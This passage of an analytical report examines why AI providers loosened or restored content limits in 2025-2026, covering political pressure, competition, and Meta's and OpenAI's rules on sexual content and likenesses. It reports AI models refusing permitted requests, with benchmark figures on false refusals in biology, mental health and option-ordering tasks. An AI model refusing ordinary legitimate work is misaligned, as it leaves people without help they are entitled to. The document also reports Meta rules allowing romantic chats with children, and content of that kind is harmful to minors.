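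Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.79. xAI marketed Grok as having fewer restrictions, yet in biology it distinguished benign from dual-use prompts better than its more cautious rivals did. Mistral's models are about as willing as Grok to write contentious political text, but Mistral Large 3 answered nearly every prompt, including the openly harmful ones. A model's permissiveness on political speech is therefore a poor guide to which biology requests it will refuse.

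J also depends on which prompts count as harmful. The dual-use prompts still have a legitimate research purpose, so refusing all of them is not clearly right. If the openly harmful prompts replace them in the calculation, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rises from 0.13 to 0.92 and Grok's rises to 0.97. Opus 4.7 stays at 0.23 because its low score comes from refusing benign prompts.

Anthropic has since relaxed some of its biology limits. A safeguard in Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, passed many biology questions to a weaker model, a step Anthropic calls a "fallback". *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, announced an update that reduced these fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Anthropic expected the biggest improvement on everyday questions, such as those about symptoms and lab results.

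That is probably a correction, given the kinds of question involved, but the 85% figure covers only fallbacks. As in the worked example, the total can fall sharply whether or not the safeguard still catches the harmful requests.

Results from other subjects are mixed. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, Fable 5 refused three, and the other 18 models refused none. Fable 5's three refusals were all in conversations about Alzheimer's disease and similar conditions. These rates are low, but a doctor or patient might reasonably ask these questions.

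Later in the year, *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) described an experiment in which models chose between a certain outcome and a gamble. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused, but the newer Opus 5.5 refused so often that the researchers left it out of their analysis. On one task, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain option came first. The order of the options doesn't affect whether a question is dangerous, so these were almost certainly false refusals.

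None of these tests repeats the 141 protein prompts, so they cannot show whether Anthropic fully reversed the change in Opus 4.7. But Claude's false refusals did not decline steadily, which suggests that over-refusal can return with a new model or filter after a provider has reduced it.

A provider can decide to tolerate mistaken refusals for a while. When people complained in June 2026 about Fable 5's safeguards on AI development, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might see "more false positives as we refine these classifiers to respond to new threats" and promised to reduce them as fast as it could.

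### Which loosening counts as correction

The correction of mistaken refusals explains loosening best where people broadly agree that the refused requests were harmless, as in programming, medicine and routine laboratory work. GPT-5's safe completions largely fit this explanation, although OpenAI relaxed its policy on wrongdoing at the same time. Fable 5's biology update probably fits too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits less well. It refused fewer adversarial prompts than its predecessor, but its responses were rated harmful nearly twice as often, mostly because it gave more responses that were mildly harmful.

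Political writing is harder to classify. Claude will now write the Future of Free Speech's contentious Facebook posts, which people who consider the posts harmless would call a correction and people who think a chatbot shouldn't write propaganda would call a change of policy. Allowing erotica or sexual images of real people is more clearly a change of policy.

Providers can also correct refusals in response to competition. Weidener and colleagues observe that providers now openly compete on low rates of false refusal. Refusals can also affect a model's place in public rankings. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but fell significantly when testers counted refusals as failures. Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, and still achieved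 the highest score recorded at the time. A company whose model can lose rank through refusals has a commercial reason to remove false ones, even if no rival is advertising permissiveness.

A change can therefore be both a correction and a response to competition, since competition is a motive and "correction" describes what changed. But competition rewards a lower floor at least as much as it rewards a correction. In the worked example, both remove the same 14,970 false refusals. The lower floor also produces 400 additional harmful answers, but these go to people who wanted them and have no reason to complain, so the provider will learn of the damage only if it tests for it or if the victims find out where the help came from.

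## Political pressure on contested speech

American conservatives had complained since early 2023 that chatbots refused requests from one political side that they would accept from the other, and that their answers were slanted. In January 2025, some of these critics took charge of the federal government. A provider can fix uneven refusals by refusing less, but slant has little to do with permissiveness, and most of the government's later demands concerned slant.

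### From complaints to an executive order

By February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's launch, critics were calling it "woke". techyes' *Openai chatgpt woke criticism culture war rules* quotes the rules OpenAI had given the people who reviewed ChatGPT's answers. Under these rules, ChatGPT should offer to describe "some viewpoints of people and movements" on a controversial topic, but should not produce hate speech or "content attempting to influence the political process".

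A year later, Google's Gemini gave the critics a better example when it produced historically inaccurate pictures of America's Founding Fathers and of Nazis. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a study by the Washington think tank Brookings, suggests that Google may have overcorrected for racial bias in training. Google responded by stopping Gemini from generating pictures of people for several months, so in this case political criticism led to more refusals.

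Joe Biden's executive order on AI had treated discrimination as a danger of the technology, as Brookings notes in a separate article. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he issued his own order, which declared that AI should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order but required nothing of AI companies.

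In March 2025, Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic but not xAI. He asked for their communications with the Biden administration about "censoring" AI, though he would have needed a subpoena to compel an answer. In July, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He argued that such answers might break the state's consumer protection law. Neither man could order a company to change its chatbot's answers, but a company might do so to avoid a long investigation.

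Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI" on 23 July 2025. The order is much narrower than his call for all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology", reported in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

### What the order requires, and of whom

The order binds the heads of federal agencies. Under the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, they may buy only language models developed according to two principles:

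- **Truth-seeking:** the model answers factual questions truthfully and admits uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** the model doesn't manipulate answers in favour of dogmas "such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Neither principle forbids refusals. Only one of the order's three examples of bias involves a refusal. In that example, a model would not make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other groups. The provider could fix that by accepting both requests or declining both. The order also says that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold privately.

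A company can comply without much burden by disclosing a system prompt, a specification or test results to show what judgments it has built into its model. Agencies should avoid demanding model weights. If an agency cancels a contract because the company won't fix a violation, the company pays to remove the model.

The White House budget office issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. Agencies must ask vendors for their usage policy, a summary document such as a model card, user guides, and a way to report biased outputs. Large providers already publish most of this. For some uses, agencies may also ask about system prompts, filters and bias tests. Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves. The guidance exempts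 national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, then turned the principles into a contract clause that binds the companies themselves. GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares that draft with the June version, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final text.

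| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality and truthfulness | Ensure both | Make "reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers |
| Ban on building in partisan judgments | Yes, with DEI named as a dogma | Yes, without naming DEI | Removed |
| Government may run its own bias tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
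| Contractor's costs if dismissed for a violation | Reasonable removal costs | Capped by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |

GSA weakened the clause while the president who had ordered it was still in office, so industry resistance is a likelier cause than a change of president. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft, as Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, welcomed the final version and said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

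The GSA's AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that formal rulemaking will follow. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term nobody has defined, and can suspend a model at any time. An official who dislikes a chatbot's answers therefore has some leverage over its maker.

By contrast, the Pentagon's written guidance of 20 October 2026 describes compliance with the order as mandatory and supplies model contract language for the original principles, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Military buyers can adapt that language to each purchase.

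### What "intellectual freedom" changed at OpenAI

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 12 February 2025, five months before the July order. Under the revision, models were to explore any topic "from any perspective" without pushing an agenda. In its announcement, OpenAI said no idea was "inherently off limits for discussion", provided the model caused no significant harm. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, a user could get help starting a tobacco company without an unrequested ethics lesson, but could not get help forging a doctor's signature.

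OpenAI also classified as many instructions as possible as guidelines, the lowest level of authority. OpenAI (2025) gives avoiding "being paternalistic" as one reason.

OpenAI kept a long list of prohibitions that no user or developer could lift. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a detailed review by the blogger Zvi, covers many of them, including limits on reproducing copyrighted text, exposing private information and promoting violent extremism. Under one limit on political content, the model could write a persuasive article for the general public but could not tailor it to sway a particular person or demographic group. Zvi found the line hard to draw, since one approved answer addressed its reader "as a parent with young daughters".

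Much of the text on controversy was already in the May 2024 edition. That edition said models should "generally engage in the discussion" when asked about a controversial topic. They should also help with persuasive writing and with arguments for or against a viewpoint, while making clear that the result did not necessarily reflect a consensus. OpenAI's products, it said, should be useful to people across the political spectrum. The 2025 edition named these ideas, placed them prominently, and made it harder to justify refusing because a topic was sensitive.

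The larger changes concerned factual disagreements and hateful content. In an example OpenAI published in 2024, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the ideal reply is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. The example reflected a rule against trying to change anyone's mind. The 2025 edition instead asked models to clarify assumptions and give critical feedback. Discouraging hate was a default behaviour in 2024, but in 2025 OpenAI made the ban on hateful content about protected groups a rule that customers could not override.

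On 13 February, the day after the new edition appeared, OpenAI removed the orange boxes that warned ChatGPT users when a message might violate its policies. Users had reported the boxes on conversations about depression, erotica and fictional violence. A member of OpenAI's model behaviour team said the aim was to reduce "gratuitous/unexplainable denials". A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the change did not affect the model's answers (*OpenAI removes certain content warnings from ChatGPT*, 2025), so it made ChatGPT look less censored without making it more permissive.

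### Whether OpenAI was responding to Trump

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, suggested that the company might be trying to impress the new administration. The timing supports his suggestion, and OpenAI had reason to seek Trump's goodwill because it had announced its Stargate data-centre project with him at the White House on 21 January. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused ChatGPT of being programmed to be woke.

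OpenAI denied that political pressure prompted the change. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI tries to 'uncensor' ChatGPT* (2025), the company attributed it to a "long-held belief in giving users more control". The denial is weak evidence by itself, because a company courting a president would probably say the same. The 2024 text is stronger evidence, because OpenAI published it six months before the election. OpenAI had also asked for comments on the rule against changing people's minds, which it later replaced. An administration hostile to DEI also had no obvious reason to want a firmer ban on hateful content.

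Another possible explanation is that earlier models refused political requests that OpenAI's rules already allowed. OpenAI compared its models with its best system of May 2024 and found that they followed the Spec much more closely. It attributed most of the improvement to training rather than to changes in the rules. However, the tests covered the whole Spec, and OpenAI did not report a separate result for politics.

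Politics probably affected how OpenAI presented the new edition, and perhaps when it did so. It explains the content less well.

### Llama 4 and the comparison with Grok

Meta was more open about wanting to change its model's politics. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics, and it blamed their training data. It reported three improvements:

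- The refusal rate on debated topics fell from 7% to less than 2%.
- On a set of debated questions, unequal refusals, in which a model declines one side's request but accepts the other's, made up less than 1%.
- Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, at a rate that Meta called comparable to Grok's.

Competition would explain the fall in total refusals, because users on every side dislike refusals. The other two results relate to conservatives' complaint about bias. A provider could achieve both of them while refusing more often, as long as it refused both sides equally. Meta worked on all three, so its figures are consistent with either competition or political pressure.

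Meta's choice of Grok as a yardstick is just as ambiguous, because Grok was a permissive rival and its owner was also working for Trump at the time. In January, Mark Zuckerberg had apologised for "too much censorship" on Meta's social networks while announcing looser moderation, according to Brookings. Llama 4 continued that change of policy, which makes a political motive more plausible at Meta than at OpenAI. But Meta's figures come from its own undisclosed test questions, and a company with such a motive would want to report a large change.

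### Whether chatbots moved to the right

If companies had been adjusting their models to please Trump, the models' political answers should have moved to the right. In late 2025, Brookings gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama and two products from conservative social networks. One was the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements on economic and social questions, and the other was a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center. The researchers asked each question three times in fresh chats. When a chatbot declined to answer, they pressed it up to five times. They compared the answers with those the researcher David Rozado had collected in 2024, using the same wording.

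Grok moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test, while the other mainstream chatbots remained left of centre when they answered. Pew's quiz, though, still classed Grok as an "establishment liberal". Grok's owner also adjusted it manually. In July 2025, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day's version named low birth rates instead.

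The study is good evidence against a general shift to the right, but weaker evidence about permissiveness, because a quiz measures a chatbot's preferences rather than its willingness to write what a user wants. OpenAI could make ChatGPT far more willing to draft a speech against immigration without changing its quiz answers.

When asked political questions, Gemini consistently refused to state a preference. Claude Sonnet 4 had usually answered with some added context, but Sonnet 4.5, released two months after the July order, refused much more often. Brookings suspects that Anthropic added safeguards against political questions, though it has no evidence of the motive. Political pressure can make a model refuse more, because a company that wants to satisfy the order may find that declining to take sides is the safest way to be neutral.

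### Measuring even-handedness

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI published a test of political bias in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, and Anthropic published its own in *Measuring political bias in Claude*. Both companies tested how models respond to requests rather than how they answer quizzes, but they defined fairness differently.

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
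|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, covering 100 topics from five political angles | 1,350 pairs, each making similar requests from opposing sides |
| What a model must do | Stay objective in every answer | Help both sides equally well |
| Refusals | One of five kinds of bias | Scored separately |
| Grader | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Main result | GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% |

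A model that writes equally fierce essays for the left and the right would rate as even-handed on Anthropic's main measure. It could lose marks for both essays on OpenAI's test, which counts amplifying a user's slant as bias. A model that declined both essays would also treat the two sides alike, so Anthropic needs a separate score for refusals. Grok, which is very permissive, scored 96% on Anthropic's measure, and the less permissive Claude scored similarly, so models can do well on it with different levels of permissiveness.

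Meta had put Llama 4 level with Grok, but Llama 4 scored 30 points lower than Grok on Anthropic's test. Both results could be right, because Meta counted answers with a strong lean, while Anthropic compared the quality of help in each pair. The difference shows how easily a company can find a measure that favours its model.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is a neutral judge of its own product, and Brookings criticised both for revealing too little about their tests. The criticism fits OpenAI better, since it gave outsiders no way to reproduce its result. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, and got broadly similar results when it repeated the grading with GPT-5.

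These tests also became useful for selling to the government. A month after Anthropic's test, the budget office published guidance that lists bias evaluations among the documents agencies may request, with "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example. Political pressure explains this demand for proof of neutrality much better than it explains the fall in refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused far less than their predecessors in the Future of Free Speech's tests, both came out before Trump signed the July order. Informal pressure had begun by then, but so had competition from Grok and the effort to correct over-refusal.

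### Limits that protect other people

The July order does not cover weapons, cyberattacks or intimate images, and OpenAI kept its rules on all of them when it embraced intellectual freedom. GSA's March draft, by contrast, would have given the government a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and forbidden the systems to refuse requests because of a company's "discretionary policies". Companies would not have had to retrain their models, but the ban would have covered every refusal based on company policy, including those that protect third parties. GSA dropped both provisions in June, as Pullin and colleagues note. The Pentagon pursued a similar demand in its dispute with Anthropic.

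The final clause gives companies a small reason to keep their safeguards, because a contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails.

Protection against discrimination was more exposed to political pressure. Companies test whether their models treat people differently by race or sex, and some state laws increasingly require such tests. *GSA's New AI Clause*, an analysis of the March draft by the law firm Baker Botts, warned that the government might treat this work as prohibited ideological content. The people this work protects, such as job applicants assessed by a model, are often not the model's users. GSA has since removed the ban on partisan judgments, which reduces the risk, but a company still cannot know whether an official will regard its efforts to prevent discrimination as "ideological".

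## Sexual content and likenesses: established providers that loosened and turned back

Political pressure explains little of the loosening on sexual content and real people's likenesses, so the remaining explanations are competition and the correction of over-refusal. In 2025, OpenAI loosened two of its rules in these areas and promised to loosen a third, and Reuters revealed that Meta had very loose rules.

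| Provider and product | Old rule | Looser rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, images in ChatGPT | Block all pictures of public figures | Allow adult public figures unless they opt out (March 2025) | Still in force in August 2025 |
| OpenAI, "adult mode" in ChatGPT | No explicit erotica | Erotica for verified adults (announced October 2025) | Shelved in March 2026, before launch |
| Meta, chatbots | No explicit content | Romantic role-play allowed, with "sensual" chats permitted even with children | Passages on children removed in August 2025 |
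| OpenAI, Sora 2 video app | "Respect creators and their rights" | Copyrighted characters allowed unless owners opt out (September 2025) | Reversal promised after three days |

### OpenAI's image rules of March 2025

OpenAI tried to stop DALL·E, its earlier family of image generators, from making any picture of a public figure. It dropped that rule on 25 March 2025, when it built a new generator into ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), users could now depict adult public figures, though any public figure could opt out. OpenAI still aimed to block erotic images, with extra safeguards against sexual deepfakes, and it did not let users edit realistic photographs of children. It also began refusing requests for pictures in the style of a living artist.

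Jang (2025), who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, gave the reasoning in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She wanted to replace blanket refusals with rules aimed at real-world harm. She argued that staff overrate the danger of a tool such as a meme generator because they can easily picture someone abusing it but rarely count the jokes and ideas that a ban prevents, and that they can also mistake their own discomfort for harm. Earlier models had refused requests such as "make this person heavier", which implied that being heavy was offensive. Jang also did not want OpenAI to decide which public figures were "important enough" to protect, so the company let people opt out through a list.

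Her argument is strongest for people who edit pictures of themselves. When the picture shows someone else, that person is hurt by a cruel joke and gets none of the fun. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* forbade users to edit images of real people without their explicit consent. But a photograph doesn't show whether its subject agreed, so OpenAI largely has to trust the user. The opt-out also puts the burden on the people depicted, who have to find out that ChatGPT can draw them and then fill in a form.

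OpenAI tested filters alone and filters combined with refusals by the chat model. On prompts that outside testers had written to break the rules, adding the refusals raised the share of safe results from 95.5% to 97.1%, but it also raised mistaken refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. OpenAI used both protections anyway, so reducing refusals was not its only aim. On prompts that resembled ordinary use, mistaken refusals stayed below 1% with either setup.

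These figures don't show that the new rule on public figures corrected over-refusal. OpenAI counted a result as unsafe if it broke the new rules, so a picture of a senator that DALL·E would have blocked now counted as safe.

The evidence that OpenAI was copying a rival is weak. The Decoder suggested that xAI's looser image rules might have put pressure on OpenAI, and Grok had by then been making pictures of public figures for seven months. Jang didn't mention rivals. She attributed the change to more precise technical controls, which would let OpenAI permit a satirical picture of a politician while blocking a sexual one. That is a plausible reason for a narrower rule, and the rule outlasted the other three changes.

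### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI had been considering erotica since May 2024, as Brown reported. A spokesperson told Quartz at the time that OpenAI had "no intention to create AI-generated pornography" and called deepfakes unacceptable. When OpenAI raised the "grown-up mode" again in February 2025, it said that many users and developers had supported the idea, in a passage that a forum member quotes in *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*

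Altman sounded less keen in August 2025, when he said on a podcast that OpenAI could do things that would "really juice growth or revenue" but conflict with its long-term goals. He said he was proud of how rarely it gave in, and gave the example of a "sex bot avatar", which OpenAI had not added to ChatGPT. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes him as adding, "But sometimes we do get tempted." xAI had introduced its companion Ani the month before, and Futurism's *A Company of Integrity* (2025) interpreted the remark as a dig at Musk.

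Two months later, on 14 October, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary* reports him as saying that OpenAI had restricted the chatbot out of concern for mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. The new principle was to "treat adult users like adults". When the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age limits on R-rated films.

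Money was probably part of the motive. Altman suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Fortune (2025) cited Deutsche Bank research that found European demand for OpenAI's subscriptions was flat. Reports at the time also described people spending less time on ChatGPT.

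It is less clear that OpenAI was responding to xAI. The Verge column *The AI sexting era has arrived* noted that xAI charged at least $30 a month for its avatars and "spicy" mode, and speculated that other AI chiefs had noticed. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought OpenAI might be trying to keep its existing users while winning others from specialist services such as Replika, which sells AI companions. *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) also describes pressure from OpenAI's own customers. Nearly 6,000 people, a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, had signed a petition to keep GPT-4o, partly because they had formed friendships and romances with it. xAI may have led OpenAI to move sooner, but OpenAI had the idea at least a year before Ani existed.

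### Why OpenAI shelved it

Hours before Altman's post, OpenAI had introduced a council of eight outside experts on mental health and technology. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the council was to help define healthy interactions with AI. In January 2026, its members unanimously opposed adult mode. They expected that some users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access the feature. One member cited people who had killed themselves after growing attached to ChatGPT and warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead, and the council's opposition alone didn't stop the project.

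The risk of children getting access was harder to dismiss. OpenAI planned to estimate each user's age with software, treat anyone it wasn't sure about as under 18, and let adults prove their age. At one point, the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would have let in about 12 million of the roughly 100 million teenagers who used ChatGPT each week. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, OpenAI told the Journal that its system met industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

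A stricter cut-off would let in fewer teenagers but make more adults prove their age. OpenAI had already accepted a similar trade-off in its image tool, which uses a classifier to detect children in uploaded photographs. OpenAI tuned the classifier to treat doubtful cases as children, and it correctly identified 97% of the photographs of children but only 78% of those of adults. Estimating age from chatbot use is a different task, but under a similarly cautious setting, a large share of the paying adults could have had to prove their age.

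OpenAI also had trouble training the model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. OpenAI had taught its models to avoid sexual material, and when engineers trained them on data that included it, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest that were hard to filter out. So loosening one limit weakened others that OpenAI meant to keep. Refusing all explicit content is a crude rule, but it doesn't require a model to distinguish legal erotica from illegal scenes.

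Some employees doubted that the feature served OpenAI's mission, and a vice president of product policy had spoken against it. According to TechSpot, OpenAI dismissed her in January, reportedly over an unrelated complaint. Investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for "relatively small upside". OpenAI was also facing at least eight lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for users' deaths.

OpenAI first postponed the launch of adult mode from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it delayed the launch again, to work on things that mattered to more users. Later that month it shelved adult mode indefinitely, saying it wanted to do long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) attributed the shelving to objections from staff and investors.

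Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) put more weight on business reasons. OpenAI was shifting its focus to corporate customers as competition from Anthropic grew, and it appeared to be preparing for a stock-market listing. Gus Hurwitz, a scholar of technology law, told Axios that this was no time to "spook potential investors". The same week, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora and scaled back shopping in ChatGPT. Neither decision had anything to do with erotica, which supports the business explanation. If that explanation is right, competition encouraged the plan and later helped to end it, because OpenAI wanted to keep consumers interested in October but was pursuing business customers by March.

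OpenAI had not revived adult mode by September 2026, when *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026) reported that it still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests. Meanwhile, on 18 August, OpenAI had launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stricter limits on explicit sexual content, violence and self-harm, according to *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026). In October, Common Sense Media found that the version's protections were not working as promised, as reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026). If OpenAI can't yet make ChatGPT reliably safe for teenagers, it would have trouble restricting erotica to adults.

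Adult mode would mostly have affected the adults who chose to use it. OpenAI planned to allow explicit text but not explicit images, voice or video, and it kept its ban on sexual deepfakes throughout. The main other people at risk would have been minors whom the age check mistook for adults.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

Evidence of competitive pressure is stronger at Meta because it comes from people describing what managers said inside the company, rather than from the date of a product launch. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that managers had found cautious chatbots uncompetitive and that Zuckerberg had pressed staff to make the bots more engaging. Its sources said Meta then made an exception for romantic role-play in its ban on explicit content. The sources were unnamed, and Meta disputed parts of the account.

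Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows* reports that in August 2025 Reuters obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages on what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training chatbots. The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". However, a bot could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable or describe sexual actions to a child during role-play, as *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* adds.

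The standards gave celebrities stronger protection than children. Staff had to reject requests for a naked picture of the singer Taylor Swift, and if the request was for a topless picture, they could have the model draw her holding "an enormous fish" instead. The rules were loose on other subjects too, allowing Meta's assistant to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to invent a story that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection if it added that the story was untrue.

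Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the examples involving children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them. It did so only after Reuters asked about them. Stone's explanation is hard to accept because, according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. The passages also included several examples and a specific age limit, which reviewers would be less likely to miss than a single bad example. Senator Edward Markey wrote to Meta that it had not changed the rules until the press exposed them.

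The document is strong evidence of what Meta allowed but weaker evidence of why. None of the passages Reuters published mentions rivals, so the argument that competition motivated the rules depends on the managers' reported remarks. A wish to correct over-refusal can't explain the rules, since hardly anyone would think it a mistake for a chatbot to refuse to flirt with a child.

Press exposure led Meta to set limits for young users. Within weeks, the company said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm and suicide with them. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. But the August changes were limited. Stone said that Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had asked about, and the company declined to release the updated document. Adults could still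 have romantic conversations with the bots.

### Sora 2

OpenAI changed course much faster on Sora 2, the video generator it launched with a social app on 30 September 2025. At first, users could make videos of copyrighted characters unless the owners had opted out. This was looser than OpenAI's approach to creators' rights in March, when its image tool refused to imitate living artists.

The launch rule for living people was stricter. Someone's face could appear only if that person had recorded themselves in the app and given permission, a feature OpenAI called a "cameo". Politicians therefore had to opt in to appearing in generated videos in September, although in March they had needed to opt out of appearing in generated images. OpenAI exempted dead historical figures, who could not record a cameo.

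The rule on characters lasted three days. On 3 October, Altman wrote that OpenAI would give rights holders finer control, closer to the opt-in rule for faces, and would try to share revenue with those who allowed their characters to appear. He presented this as a response to feedback from rights holders, many of whom he described as excited about fan-made videos. Rights holders also had the means to sue, and the studios had sued MiniMax two weeks before Sora 2 appeared.

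The exception for the dead lasted a little longer. Users made degrading videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and on 16 October, after his estate complained, OpenAI paused depictions of him and offered other estates a way to opt out. Four days later it promised stronger protections in a joint statement with the union SAG-AFTRA and the actor Bryan Cranston, whose likeness had appeared without his consent. OpenAI had required consent from living people from the start, so the Cranston videos were a failure to enforce its existing rule.

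No internal document or manager's statement shows that OpenAI was copying a more permissive rival with Sora 2. An opt-out rule was also attractive regardless of what rivals did, because a new social app needs videos that people want to share, and famous characters are a free source of them.

Tighter control gave OpenAI something to negotiate over, and it later agreed a three-year licence with Disney covering characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The deal collapsed in March 2026, before any money changed hands, when OpenAI announced the end of Sora. The Next Web reported that the app used a lot of computing power for the revenue it earned, so cost is a likelier reason for the closure than complaints about likenesses.

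### Providers that advertised restraint

Some competitors saw an advantage in refusing. Nine days after Altman announced adult mode, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said the company would not build chatbots for simulated erotica. Microsoft was one of OpenAI's largest investors, so the remark was a public break with a partner. Microsoft had little to lose by refusing, because it sells mostly to businesses, which have little use for an erotic chatbot.

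Character.ai had more to lose from banning pornographic content, but its guidelines ban it anyway. The company sells conversations with invented characters and says it has more than 20 million users a month, many of whom want romance. The Verge reports that users have found ways around the filters for years, which lets Character.ai advertise a limit without losing everyone who dislikes it. A published ban may therefore be stricter than what users experience.

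Altman was also advertising restraint when he made his August remark about the avatar, and two months later he announced erotica. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because a text mode is not an avatar. But the episode is a reason not to read too much into Suleyman's promise, because Microsoft has not had to keep it while losing consumers to a more permissive rival.

### How the limits came back

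Of these cases, only Meta's has direct evidence that managers loosened limits because cautious products were losing. Adult mode had a documented commercial motive, but no document ties it to xAI. The argument that the image rules were imitation depends on dates and outsiders' inferences.

How quickly a provider restores a limit seems to depend less on how serious the harm is than on how much trouble the affected people can make for the company. Film studios could sue OpenAI or offer it a valuable licence, and Altman gave way to them in three days. King's estate took about two weeks to get limits restored. Children chatting with Meta's bots had no comparable representative, and the passages about them stayed in Meta's standards until a reporter obtained the document.

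Adult mode complicates the idea that market pressure weakens limits that annoy users and leaves other people exposed. OpenAI kept its ban on erotica even though the ban annoyed paying users and lifting it for adults would have put few third parties at risk. Investors and business customers mattered more to OpenAI than the people who wanted erotica. Its limits on sexual images of real people and children never depended on these commercial considerations. OpenAI kept those limits through every change and added to them in November 2026 by releasing a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

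## When a government customer demands fewer limits

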